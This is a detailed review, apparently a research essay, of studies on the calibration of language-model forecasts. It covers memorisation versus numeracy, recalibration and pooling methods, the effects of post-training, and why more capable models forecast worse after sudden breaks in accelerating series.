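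Researchers can also invent a simulated world or ask for a value that nobody has calculated before, as OPENESTIMATE did with averages for randomly chosen subgroups. These methods prevent a model from recalling the answer, but the results may not apply to the questions that planners ask. Researchers can instead train a model only on text from before a certain year, but Eliseev and Seleznev note that such models are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones, so their performance is weak evidence of how the leading systems perform.

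### Models and the economists' panel

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) looked for signs of recall in economic judgement. They gave 15 models 885 propositions that the Clark Center in Chicago had put to panels of leading economists between 2011 and 2026. Models and economists chose from five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rated their confidence out of ten. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the economists' most common answer, so accuracy here means agreement with the economists, not factual correctness. The models' accuracy ranged from 45% to 65%.

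The models were less accurate on recent propositions, as one would expect if they were repeating a consensus from their training data. But the trend was weak, and about three-quarters of it disappeared when Gürdal and Torul controlled for how much the economists disagreed and how many were uncertain. The researchers conclude that the models do poorly on contested questions rather than new ones, and depend on a clear consensus in their training data.

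Recall of training data isn't needed to explain the result. An economist picked at random from a panel gives the most common answer 90% of the time if 90% of the panel agrees, but only 40% of the time if that answer has 40% support. Accuracy measured this way would fall on contested questions for anyone, whether they relied on memory or on reasoning.

The change in error at the training cut-off is better evidence, though it is mixed. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by a statistically significant 0.21 on the five-point scale just after its cut-off, but Claude 3 Haiku's did not change significantly. Gürdal and Torul tested only these two models, both old, because too few propositions dated from after the newer models' cut-offs.

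The audit also found that 13 of the 15 models had a lower calibration error than the economists, whose error was 0.218. Yet the economists' average confidence was only 5 points above their accuracy, a smaller gap than for any model except GPT-5.2. The two measures differ because the most confident economists matched the majority less often than moderately confident ones did, which the average gap does not show. Both measures are unfair to the economists, who were rating confidence in their own opinions, because a specialist who confidently holds a minority view counts as overconfident even if she is right.

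### What each explanation predicts

Numeracy and memorisation predict different things in four kinds of test:

| Test | If numeracy explains the results | If memorisation explains them | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen quantities | Skill carries over to events after the cut-off | Error jumps at each model's own cut-off | Large jumps on economic series and tournament questions, but near-ties with skilled forecasters on live questions |
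| Altered inputs | Forecasts change only as far as the new figures justify | Forecasts stay near the remembered value or lose their accuracy | No model passed the fake date tests |
| Rare facts | Estimates get worse, but ranges widen to match | Estimates are precise for famous cases and poor for obscure ones | Errors for share prices were five times as large for small companies as for the largest |
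| Interval width | Ranges widen with the horizon and with weaker evidence | Ranges are very narrow around remembered values, with no sound basis for the width elsewhere | Ranges widen somewhat on harder questions, but too little |

Memorisation better explains the results in the first three rows when the events are in the training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also cite a study in which changing the numbers in financial statements reduced models' predictions to chance, and another in which models' intervals for stock returns were better calibrated than people's. The second result would favour the models only if the returns came from after their training cut-off.

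Live contests are the main evidence against a pure recall explanation. A model forecasting in January could not have memorised the April 2026 petrol price, yet the Metaculus bot team roughly matched the Pros. Published forecasts, fresh news and pooling may account for part of that result.

Evidence from prediction markets is harder to interpret. On the Polymarket questions that Li and colleagues used, the Claude models did no better on events from before 2025 than on later ones, so recall apparently gave them little help. Many of those questions may have been too obscure to remember. Heavily traded questions were no harder than others in the earlier period but were harder in the later one, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of memory. However, one of the Qwen models showed the same change, even though Li and colleagues say its training data ended before both periods, so something else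 about the heavily traded questions probably changed too.

A model can also use both recall and calculation in a single answer. To estimate Montréal's population in 2027, it could recall the last census and a typical growth rate, then calculate the result as a demographer would. Likewise, a model that recalled the life tables in LifeEval still had to turn them into a probability. A jump in error at the cut-off therefore measures how much a model gained from knowing the answer, but doesn't show that the model has no skill without it.

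Memory might even contribute to ranges that are too narrow. If a model can't distinguish remembered figures from guesses, it may give both the same narrow range. GPT-4o readily gave stock index levels that were 17% off, which fits this idea but is weak evidence because nobody asked it for ranges. Researchers could test the idea by asking a model for 90% ranges for the same series before and after its training cut-off. If the model can distinguish recall from guesswork, its ranges would be much wider for the later months, and its coverage would stay close to 90%.

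## Do training, prompting and pooling explain it?

If a forecaster's "90%" predictions come true 75% of the time, replacing each "90%" with "75%" can make them well calibrated without teaching the forecaster any arithmetic or new facts. Good calibration in language models may likewise come from how developers train them and how users prompt them, pool their answers and correct the results. If so, changing any of these steps should change calibration, even if the model's knowledge and numeracy stay the same. The same pooling and correction should also improve people's forecasts.

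### Correcting forecasts with past results

Platt scaling puts every forecast through one formula. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) writes it in logarithms, but it is easier to read in odds:

corrected odds = c × (stated odds)^a

1. Collect past forecasts with known outcomes and convert each to odds, so that 90% becomes 9 to 1.
2. Find the values of a and c that give the corrected forecasts the best logarithmic score.
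3. Put each new forecast through the formula with those values.

If a is 0.5 and c is 1, the formula changes a forecast of 90% to 75%. This would undo the misreading of the probability scale that Winman and colleagues described. If a is above 1, the formula moves forecasts away from 50%, which helps when the forecaster is too cautious.

Isotonic regression uses no formula. It assumes only that events with higher forecasts should happen at least as often as events with lower ones:

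1. Sort the past forecasts and work out how often the events happened at each stated probability.
2. Wherever a higher forecast has a lower frequency than the one before it, merge the two groups.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.
4. Replace each new forecast with the frequency of its group.

Suppose a model gave ten events a 60% chance, ten 70%, ten 80% and ten 90%, and 5, 7, 6 and 8 of them happened. The events given 70% happened more often than those given 80%, so the method merges the two groups. Of the 20 events in the merged group, 13 happened, so both forecasts become 65%. The 60% and 90% forecasts become 50% and 80%, the rates at which those events happened.

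Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested both methods on 1,614 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Their version of Platt scaling starts from the stated probability instead of its odds. They also built their own corrector, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Forecast | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
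|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.104 | 0.723 | 0.146 |
| Average of three runs | 0.100 | 0.736 | 0.143 |
| Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.723 | 0.129 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.724 | 0.129 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.027 | 0.742 | 0.125 |
| Human crowd | 0.055 | 0.958 | 0.061 |

After Platt scaling, Claude was better calibrated than the human crowd, but its Brier score was still about twice as high. Outcome uncertainty is the same for both, and both calibration errors are small, so nearly all of the remaining gap must come from resolution. Platt scaling could not improve resolution because it never changes which of two events has the higher forecast.

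The comparison favors the model in one way and the crowd in others. Dai and colleagues corrected the model's forecasts but not the crowd's, which makes the model's calibration look better by comparison. But the human figures are averages over many people or trades, and the Polymarket figures include prices up to the market's close, when the answer may have been nearly clear. Those late prices probably explain part of the crowd's lead in resolution.

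The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model that takes the question as well as the first forecast as input, so it can change which events are ranked as more likely. It produces a distribution over the event's probability. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), for example, both average 60%, but the second is much more spread out. Outcomes alone can't show which is right, since each event either happens or doesn't, so Dai and colleagues also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts. The calibrator's spread predicted forecasting errors better than the models' stated confidence did.

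A correction can also fail on new questions. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, Platt scaling raised the calibration error of another model, Qwen3-32B, from 0.097 to 0.148. Isotonic regression did almost as badly, while the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator lowered the error to 0.059.

Even the direction in which forecasts need correcting varies. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system that averages ten runs of a model, set a to √3, which turns 70% into 81%. This improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The same value slightly worsened the forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), raising their score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

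*AIA Forecaster* also applies the correction to superforecasters, and suggests that a fair comparison may require this. The best value of *a* for the superforecasters was 1.72, almost exactly √3, so their forecasts had also been too cautious. The AI system still scored better than they did, so its lead didn't depend on correcting only its own forecasts. A study that corrects only the machine's forecasts can't rule out that possibility.

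### What pooling changes

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain the benefit of averaging yes-or-no forecasts with an exact identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 60% and 90% and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Their average forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of 0.15, the distance between each forecast and the average. The reduction in error from averaging therefore depends only on how far apart the forecasts are.

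Leading models disagree less than one might hope. With five forecasts allowed on each of 113 Metaculus questions, the best mix that Aitchison and colleagues found used four different models. Leaving out Grok 4 worsened the combined forecasts most, even though it ranked only third by itself, because its forecasts were the least similar to the others'. The study gives no margins of error, so a different mix may be best on other questions.

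Pooling can do very little to improve estimates of quantities. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to estimation questions from 15 open models. Averaging 30 of one model's answers on a logarithmic scale typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

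The reason is that when a model is wrong about a quantity, it is wrong in much the same way every time. In the typical model, a share ρ = 0.906 of the variation in error was common to all of its answers to a question. The number of independent answers that N such answers are worth is:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Thirty answers from the same model therefore give about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models would give only about as much as 1.65, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

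The spread of a model's repeated answers therefore understates its uncertainty. If errors follow a bell curve with no overall bias, a 90% range built from that spread would contain the truth only about 40% of the time. Debate between models makes the problem worse. Three rounds reduced the disagreement within a team by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so the team looked far more certain and was hardly more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fairly small models with extended reasoning turned off, and larger models that can search may share less of their error.

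Averaging repeated answers to yes-or-no questions works somewhat better, though more for accuracy than for calibration. In the test by Dai and colleagues, averaging ten runs of Qwen3-32B improved its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143, about as much as Platt scaling did. It also raised the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700, which Platt scaling can't do. But the calibration error fell only from 0.111 to 0.097, compared with 0.079 after Platt scaling.

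When forecasters give whole distributions, the combined forecast depends on whether one averages their quantiles or their probabilities. Suppose two models' 90% ranges for Montréal's population are 4.4 to 4.6 million and 4.9 to 5.1 million. Averaging their quantiles gives 4.65 to 4.85 million, which is as narrow as either range and overlaps neither. Averaging their probabilities gives roughly 4.42 to 5.08 million, because the combined range includes the models' disagreement. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that averaging quantiles gives the sharper result. For overprecise models, averaging probabilities is probably safer.

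Pooling changes both accuracy and spread, so the fairer comparison is between pooled models and pooled people. If a group of models outperforms one specialist, the averaging may be the reason. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues that compared the median of 12 models with a crowd of 925 people. It found no statistically significant difference, but it used only 31 questions, which is too few to rule out a sizeable one.

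Douven also tested 15 models on 94 questions from the prediction market Manifold, all settled after the models' training cut-offs. A formula with learned weights for each model did better than any single model or simple average. But the models remained much less accurate than the market, even when the comparison used the market's price from each model's cut-off date.

### Prompts and simulated panels

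Changing a prompt's instructions seems to matter little for accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found a negligible effect overall, and one prompt that a superforecaster wrote made forecasts worse. Adding information to the prompt can matter much more, as the study of simulated finance executives shows.

In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, GPT-5.4 played the part of each executive and predicted that person's rating of the US economy from 0 to 100. For executives answering the survey for the first time, the spread of the model's answers within a quarter was on average 0.26 of the real spread. When the prompt included an executive's earlier answers, the ratio was 0.90. These figures describe different groups of people, so they don't isolate the effect of the prompt, but a test that changed the prompt for the same responses supports such an effect. Company details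 and web search together explained about 10% of the variation in executives' answers, while their earlier answers alone explained 31%.

Someone who simulated a panel of unfamiliar specialists could therefore get answers that agree far too closely, and mistake that agreement for certainty. Repeating the question wouldn't help, since the model gave nearly the same rating each time. Supplying people's earlier answers restores the spread, but that spread comes from the people, not the model. Even a perfect simulation of executives would reproduce their overly narrow ranges for share returns, because it aims to match what they state rather than what happens.

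### How training alters confidence

A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a "base" model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and converse, a stage called post-training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models should be fairly well calibrated. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability would improve the model's predictions, and training should make such an easy improvement.

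The argument works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of the argument and tested the rest by sampling many answers and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable in post-trained models and in base models that reasoned step by step.

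Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of post-training on multiple-choice questions, using token probabilities. The averages for their six open models are:

| Version | Share correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, in chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

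Post-training made the models slightly more accurate and much worse calibrated. A loss of numeracy can't easily explain this, because a less numerate model would be unlikely to answer more questions correctly. However, the base models were well calibrated only in their token probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them to state a percentage for each option, their average calibration error was 0.39.

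The chat format adds to the problem because models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. When the same answer appeared in the user's message instead of the model's, models' stated confidence was 18 points lower on average and they were better calibrated. Users can apply this remedy by pasting an answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right.

Rewards are another cause. In much of the training that teaches models to reason, an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks have the same flaw, because "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty for misplaced confidence:

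reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a chance p of being right, stating a confidence of p gives the highest expected reward, p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. With a logarithmic penalty instead, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.19, so the model could do better by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero, for a reward of 0.

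Damani and colleagues trained a small model both ways on questions that require combining several facts. With the ordinary reward, it got 63.0% right and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model that always claimed certainty would get. With the added penalty, it got 62.1% right and had a calibration error of 0.03. This is the best evidence that training can change calibration without changing accuracy. The benefit was smaller on six other sets of questions, where the calibration error was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the penalty.

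Training on real forecasts has had similarly mixed results. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about news events, using the logarithmic score as the reward. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104 and its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. But when Dai and colleagues tested the trained model on Kalshi, its calibration error was 0.159, compared with 0.097 for the original model.

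All of these experiments concern answers that are right or wrong. For quantities, *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) reports that rewarding a model on the whole spread of its sampled answers made that spread a better guide to its errors. The study measured the coverage of 90% intervals only after adjusting their width further, so it doesn't show that training alone produces intervals of the right width.

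### Confidence inside the model

Post-training might damage only the confidence a model states and leave better information inside it. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for such information with probes that estimate from a model's hidden states whether its answer will prove correct. They tested an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster, and two general models:

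| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were much better calibrated than stated confidence, but they were trained on thousands of answers with known outcomes, while stated confidence was not adjusted using any outcomes. For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones no better than stated confidence did, so Platt scaling of the stated confidence might have closed most of the calibration gap. In a related test on mathematics, isotonic regression on one model's stated confidence gave a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The case for hidden information is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, because its probe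 also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger version of Eternis-Forecaster answer without reasoning. It gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, with almost the same confidence, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. Written calculations can therefore explain little of this model's confidence. But the questions had short answers, such as names, and a forecast of next year's inflation might depend more on written calculations.

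Probes can also recover ranges. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* trained probes to estimate the quantiles of a model's sampled answers without drawing the samples. This saves computing time, but the estimates reproduce any overprecision in the sampled answers, because the probes are trained to predict the model's distribution rather than the true value.

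### Separating these effects from numeracy

An experiment on ranges could change one part of the training at a time, as Damani and colleagues did. Researchers would take three versions of one open model: the base version, the ordinary post-trained version, and one whose reward includes the interval score. They would give each version a numeracy test, then ask it for quantiles for about 500 quantities whose values become known only after the model's release. With that many independent questions, the margin of error at 90% coverage would be under 3 percentage points. Specialists could divide the same questions among themselves, using the same background figures.

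For a random half of the questions, everyone would also get a calculator and a program that rejects incoherent quantiles. The researchers would report coverage and the interval score for single forecasters and for equal-sized teams of models and people, before and after a correction fitted on other questions.

If numeracy explains the models' advantage, the calculator should help the less numerate forecasters most and narrow the gap between models and specialists. If training explains it, coverage should differ between versions of the model that do equally well on the numeracy test. If pooling and correction explain it, the advantage should disappear once the specialists' forecasts are pooled and corrected in the same way.

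## Whether calibration carries over to sudden breaks and unobservable risks

A correction fitted to past forecasts works only if new questions resemble the old ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, notes that calibration commonly gets worse when the data shift. One severe shift occurs when a quantity that has been growing faster and faster suddenly turns, as infections do in an epidemic. For some risks, there are too few outcomes to check whether calibration has failed.

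### Forecasts of a simulated world

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models can make worse forecasts. They used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, raise money and fight wars. Computer players played each game, and the researchers froze it at turn 60. A language model then read a long report on that world and forecast quantities such as the money in a civilisation's treasury, 30 to 210 turns ahead. For each quantity, it gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The games were newly generated, so no model could have memorised the answers.

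Merrill and colleagues used the CRPS to score the whole distribution of each forecast. They then correlated 28 models' scores with the models' ranks on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. More capable models tended to forecast better at 30 turns (a correlation of +0.67) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42).

The second figure has a wide margin of error, from −0.72 to −0.02, and several of the 28 models are close variants of one another. But when Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, the correlation was −0.68. It is therefore fairly certain that the correlation is negative, but its size remains uncertain.

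The reversal appeared in quantities that can collapse. Treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the simulated worlds, and territory, population and the number of cities also often declined. At 210 turns, more capable models did worse on all four. They did slightly better on the number of technologies, which never falls in the game, and on a civilisation's overall score. The paper's main text gives the probability of this split arising by chance as 1 in 64. According to an appendix, the probability is higher because all six quantities come from the same worlds, and only the treasury result is significant by itself.

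Misreading the reports doesn't explain the errors. In the companion paper *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) asked nine models for figures already in the reports, and the models made almost no mistakes. Yet at the longest horizons, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain 80% of outcomes, and here it can't have contained much more than half.

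Coverage averaged over all horizons can hide such a failure. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports this in models trained on series of numbers instead of text. Their calibration error at the worst horizon more than doubled between short and long forecasting tasks, but the pooled figure did not show this.

### Exponential growth and straight lines

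To find out what causes the reversal, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. Each day:

new infections = β × S × I / N

Here S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected, N the population and β the rate of transmission. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow exponentially. Sometime between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cuts β by 30% to 70%. The language models received only the first 60 days of data, as unlabelled numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

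On these series, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62. On series that rose in a straight line and then dropped suddenly, it was +0.61. The margins of error, −0.83 to −0.26 and +0.30 to +0.82, do not overlap. (An appendix describes the straight-line result as no correlation at all, which contradicts the main text but would still differ from the epidemics.)

Much of the contrast comes down to arithmetic. Cases that double every ten days double 21 times in 210 days, growing about two-million-fold. A forecaster who thinks there is slightly more than a 10% chance of that growth continuing must put the 90th percentile at or above that level. A line that rises by five cases a day adds only 1,050 in the same time. If the growth stops, a forecaster who estimated its rate precisely can therefore make a much larger error than one who barely noticed it.

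Merrill and colleagues conclude that the reversal needs both accelerating growth and a break. Their experiments show that a break alone is not enough, but they did not test accelerating growth without a break, so they can't say how much the break contributes.

Post-training made the errors worse. Merrill and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 100 simulated epidemics. At 210 days, post-training raised the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, but on none of the straight-line series. The larger base model also did worse than the smaller base model on the epidemics, so size has a separate effect.

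### Better calibrated at the 90th percentile, with worse scores

Most of the reversal in the game came from the 90th percentile. On the four quantities that can collapse, the correlation between capability and the quality of that percentile fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed.

The evidence suggests that more capable models are less overprecise. Outcomes should fall below the forecast 90th percentile 90% of the time, but they did so 61% of the time at the longest horizon in the game and only 21% of the time in forecasts of real measles outbreaks 16 weeks ahead. In both cases, the more capable models were better calibrated at this percentile. They also gave wider ranges. Their overall scores were still worse.

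In an invented example, two models forecast weekly cases in ten outbreaks. Nine reach 1,000 cases and the tenth collapses to 100.

| | Cautious model | Capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 800 for all ten | 1,200 for eight, 900 for one, 50,000 for the one that collapses |
| Outcomes below the 90th percentile | 10% | 90% |
| Average pinball loss at the 90th percentile | 169 | 524 |
| Stated chance of more than 500 cases | 60% | 90% |
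| Brier score for "more than 500 cases" | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The capable model's 90th percentile is perfectly calibrated, but its average loss is three times as large because of one enormous overshoot.

Merrill and colleagues explain the worse scores differently, arguing that the raised percentile helps in the rare cases where the outcome is high but does more harm in the many routine cases where it stays low. This account is hard to reconcile with the measles forecasts, in which about four in five outcomes were above the stated 90th percentile. The worse scores there more likely came from a few huge overshoots. At least three models had an average error score above 100,000 cases on the measles series, while three older Mistral models scored about 400.

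Which model ranks higher also depends on the scale used for scoring, as Bosse and colleagues found when they rescored COVID-19 forecasts. If the example were scored on the logarithms of the case counts, the capable model would have an average loss of 0.09 and the cautious one 0.20, so the ranking would reverse.

### What a yes-or-no score leaves out

The capable model gets a better Brier score in the example because the penalty on a yes-or-no question can't exceed 1. The model was penalised 0.81 for giving a 90% chance of more than 500 cases in the outbreak that collapsed. The penalty would have been the same if its 90th percentile had been 2,000 cases instead of 50,000.

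The same thing happened in the game, where the correlation between capability and forecast quality was +0.45 on yes-or-no questions. Merrill and colleagues then converted the models' percentiles into probabilities of exceeding a threshold, so they could apply both scores to the same forecasts. For the four quantities that can collapse, the correlation was +0.50 using the Brier score and −0.51 using the CRPS.

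The choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference. For measles at 16 weeks, Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds, from a level that 90% of actual outcomes exceeded to one that only 10% exceeded. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. Since the CRPS covers every possible threshold, most of the more capable models' disadvantage on it must come from levels outside that range, probably far above it. Few people would write a forecasting question about a level that almost no outbreak reaches.

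A near-tie with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which uses the Brier score, could therefore hide this kind of failure. A better Brier score can also still be poor. Lee and colleagues report an average of 0.264 for nine models at 210 turns, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

### Outbreaks, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues found the reversal in four kinds of real data as well. In each case the models saw unlabelled numbers:

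| Series | Horizon | Correlation between capability and forecast quality |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices, 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices, 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles cases, 1,339 state-level seasons, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| The same measles seasons | 16 weeks | −0.42 |

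The researchers chose the first three series because a break had already happened, so these series show that the failure occurs in real data, but not how often a user would encounter it. The measles data are better evidence of frequency because they include every pre-vaccine season with adequate records, whether mild or severe.

If the reversal came from something about disease data in general, it should also have appeared with influenza, even though flu outbreaks rise less steeply. Merrill and colleagues, who had specified in advance that accelerating growth was the trigger, found no reversal in flu. The correlation was +0.14 on modern US surveillance data and +0.22 on the most explosive outbreaks between 1919 and 1951.

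These results are weak evidence that influenza is different. With 27 models, a correlation of +0.14 has an uncertainty range of roughly −0.25 to +0.50, so a mild reversal remains possible. The historical test used only seven models and provides almost no evidence.

No comparison with people is possible yet. Lee and colleagues had ten members of the public forecast 24 quantities in the game. Their pooled forecasts scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading probability evenly over the answers. The trial was small and too hard for its participants, so it does not show how experts would do. Experts might make the opposite error, as specialists in the COVID-19 survey did when they underestimated UK infections.

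### Telling the model what the numbers are

Telling the model what it was forecasting, as an analyst normally would, helped unevenly. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and the start date, the correlation for COVID-19 rose from −0.49 to +0.39. The correlation for house prices also went from negative to positive. The simulated epidemics and measles improved less, and hyperinflation did not improve.

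Part of the gain on COVID-19 may come from memorized training data. A model given the country and date can draw on data about when the waves peaked, which would not help with a new disease. The measles results are more reassuring. In one test, the prompt added only that the numbers described a communicable disease, without naming the disease, state or year. This raised the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks.

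Lack of knowledge can't explain the failure on hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to each country's economy at the time, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty". It then followed the trend and gave estimates about seven million times too high, which is a large error even on a logarithmic scale.

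A general warning had even less effect. The sentence "the current trend may or may not continue" weakened the reversal only for house prices and left it in place for COVID-19 and hyperinflation. One would expect this if the models already had the information that trends can end but gave it too little weight when producing a number.

The evidence so far suggests that longer reasoning would not fix the problem. Most models did the epidemic, price and measles forecasts at their lowest reasoning setting, but in the game they ran at their default settings. There, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned before answering, compared with −0.42 for all 28, though 11 models are too few for a firm conclusion. Merrill and colleagues reran three leading models on 300 measles series with extended reasoning. The models' scores changed by about 4% at most at 16 and 20 weeks,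 though GPT-5.1 improved more at 8 and 12 weeks. The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, so the results don't show how the latest generation would do.

### Risks that nobody can check

All these forecasts had outcomes, even if some came from a game. But many of the estimates that governments and companies want from experts will never have enough outcomes to show whether the experts were well calibrated. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities.

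Twenty years without such an epidemic would be only slight evidence for the lower figure. The chance of seeing none in that time would be 94% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 74% if it were 1.5%.

Questions about the effects of a decision have a similar problem, because only one version of history happens. Alexander reports that around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than at ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show cause and effect, since a bad economy can decide an election and then continue after it.

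A simulated world avoids both difficulties. Lee and colleagues propose restarting the same saved game many times with different random numbers and treating the share of runs in which an event happens as its true probability. Researchers can also change one thing in a saved game, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and compare what follows. Alexander hopes the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts will be about as large in the game as in the real world, but this is untested. Lee and colleagues also warn that skill in a world with fixed rules and simple computer opponents may not transfer.

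### A simulated panel of experts

For real risks, organisations often use the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation that the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Specialists give estimates and reasons independently, read an anonymous summary of the group's views, and then revise their figures. A study with three rounds typically takes three or four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced everyone involved with a language model:

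1. The model answers as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a security compliance officer. Each reads the same evidence and gives an estimate with reasons.
2. Another copy of the model, acting as mediator, summarises where the five agree and disagree, without saying who held which view.
3. Each simulated specialist confirms or revises the estimate.
4. The average of the final estimates is the panel's answer.

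Lorenz and Fritz applied the method to cybersecurity, where a risk assessor might want to estimate how much an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success. Since nobody can observe that directly, they first tested the simulated specialists on the known success rates of AI systems on three security benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked for an estimate based on the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlations between estimated and actual rates ranged from 0.87 to 0.95.

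The models used the information they received. On the Cybench benchmark, the correlation was around zero or negative when the prompt hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, and above 0.85 when it included them. But filling a gap in a table of similar systems is much easier than estimating a risk that nobody has measured. In one example, the model placed the missing system between a stronger and a weaker one and chose a figure in the middle. This method doesn't work for an unobserved risk, because there are no similar measured cases to place it between.

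### High correlation with bad calibration

Lorenz and Fritz call this a test of calibration, which they define as a positive correlation with the true values together with intervals that have roughly the right coverage. For the test, they chose two kinds of correlation and the average error, none of which measures coverage.

Correlation shows whether higher estimates go with higher true values. It ignores whether the estimates are at the right level. Suppose a panel estimates four probabilities and gives 90% intervals:

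| True probability | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 50–60% |
| 20% | 60% | 55–65% |
| 30% | 65% | 60–70% |
| 40% | 70% | 65–75% |

The estimates correlate perfectly with the true values, but they are 37.5 percentage points too high on average, and none of the intervals contains the true value. If these are the chances of completing four required steps, each given success in the earlier ones, a risk model multiplies them to get the chance of overall success. The true values give 0.24%, but the panel's estimates give 15%, more than 60 times as high.

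Correlation can also make a reasonable estimate look terrible. On two of the benchmarks, Lorenz and Fritz used a baseline that estimated each hidden result as the average of the others. Beating this baseline on correlation means very little. Leaving out a high result lowers the average slightly, and leaving out a low one raises it slightly, so the estimates have a correlation of exactly −1 with the true values, however small their errors are.

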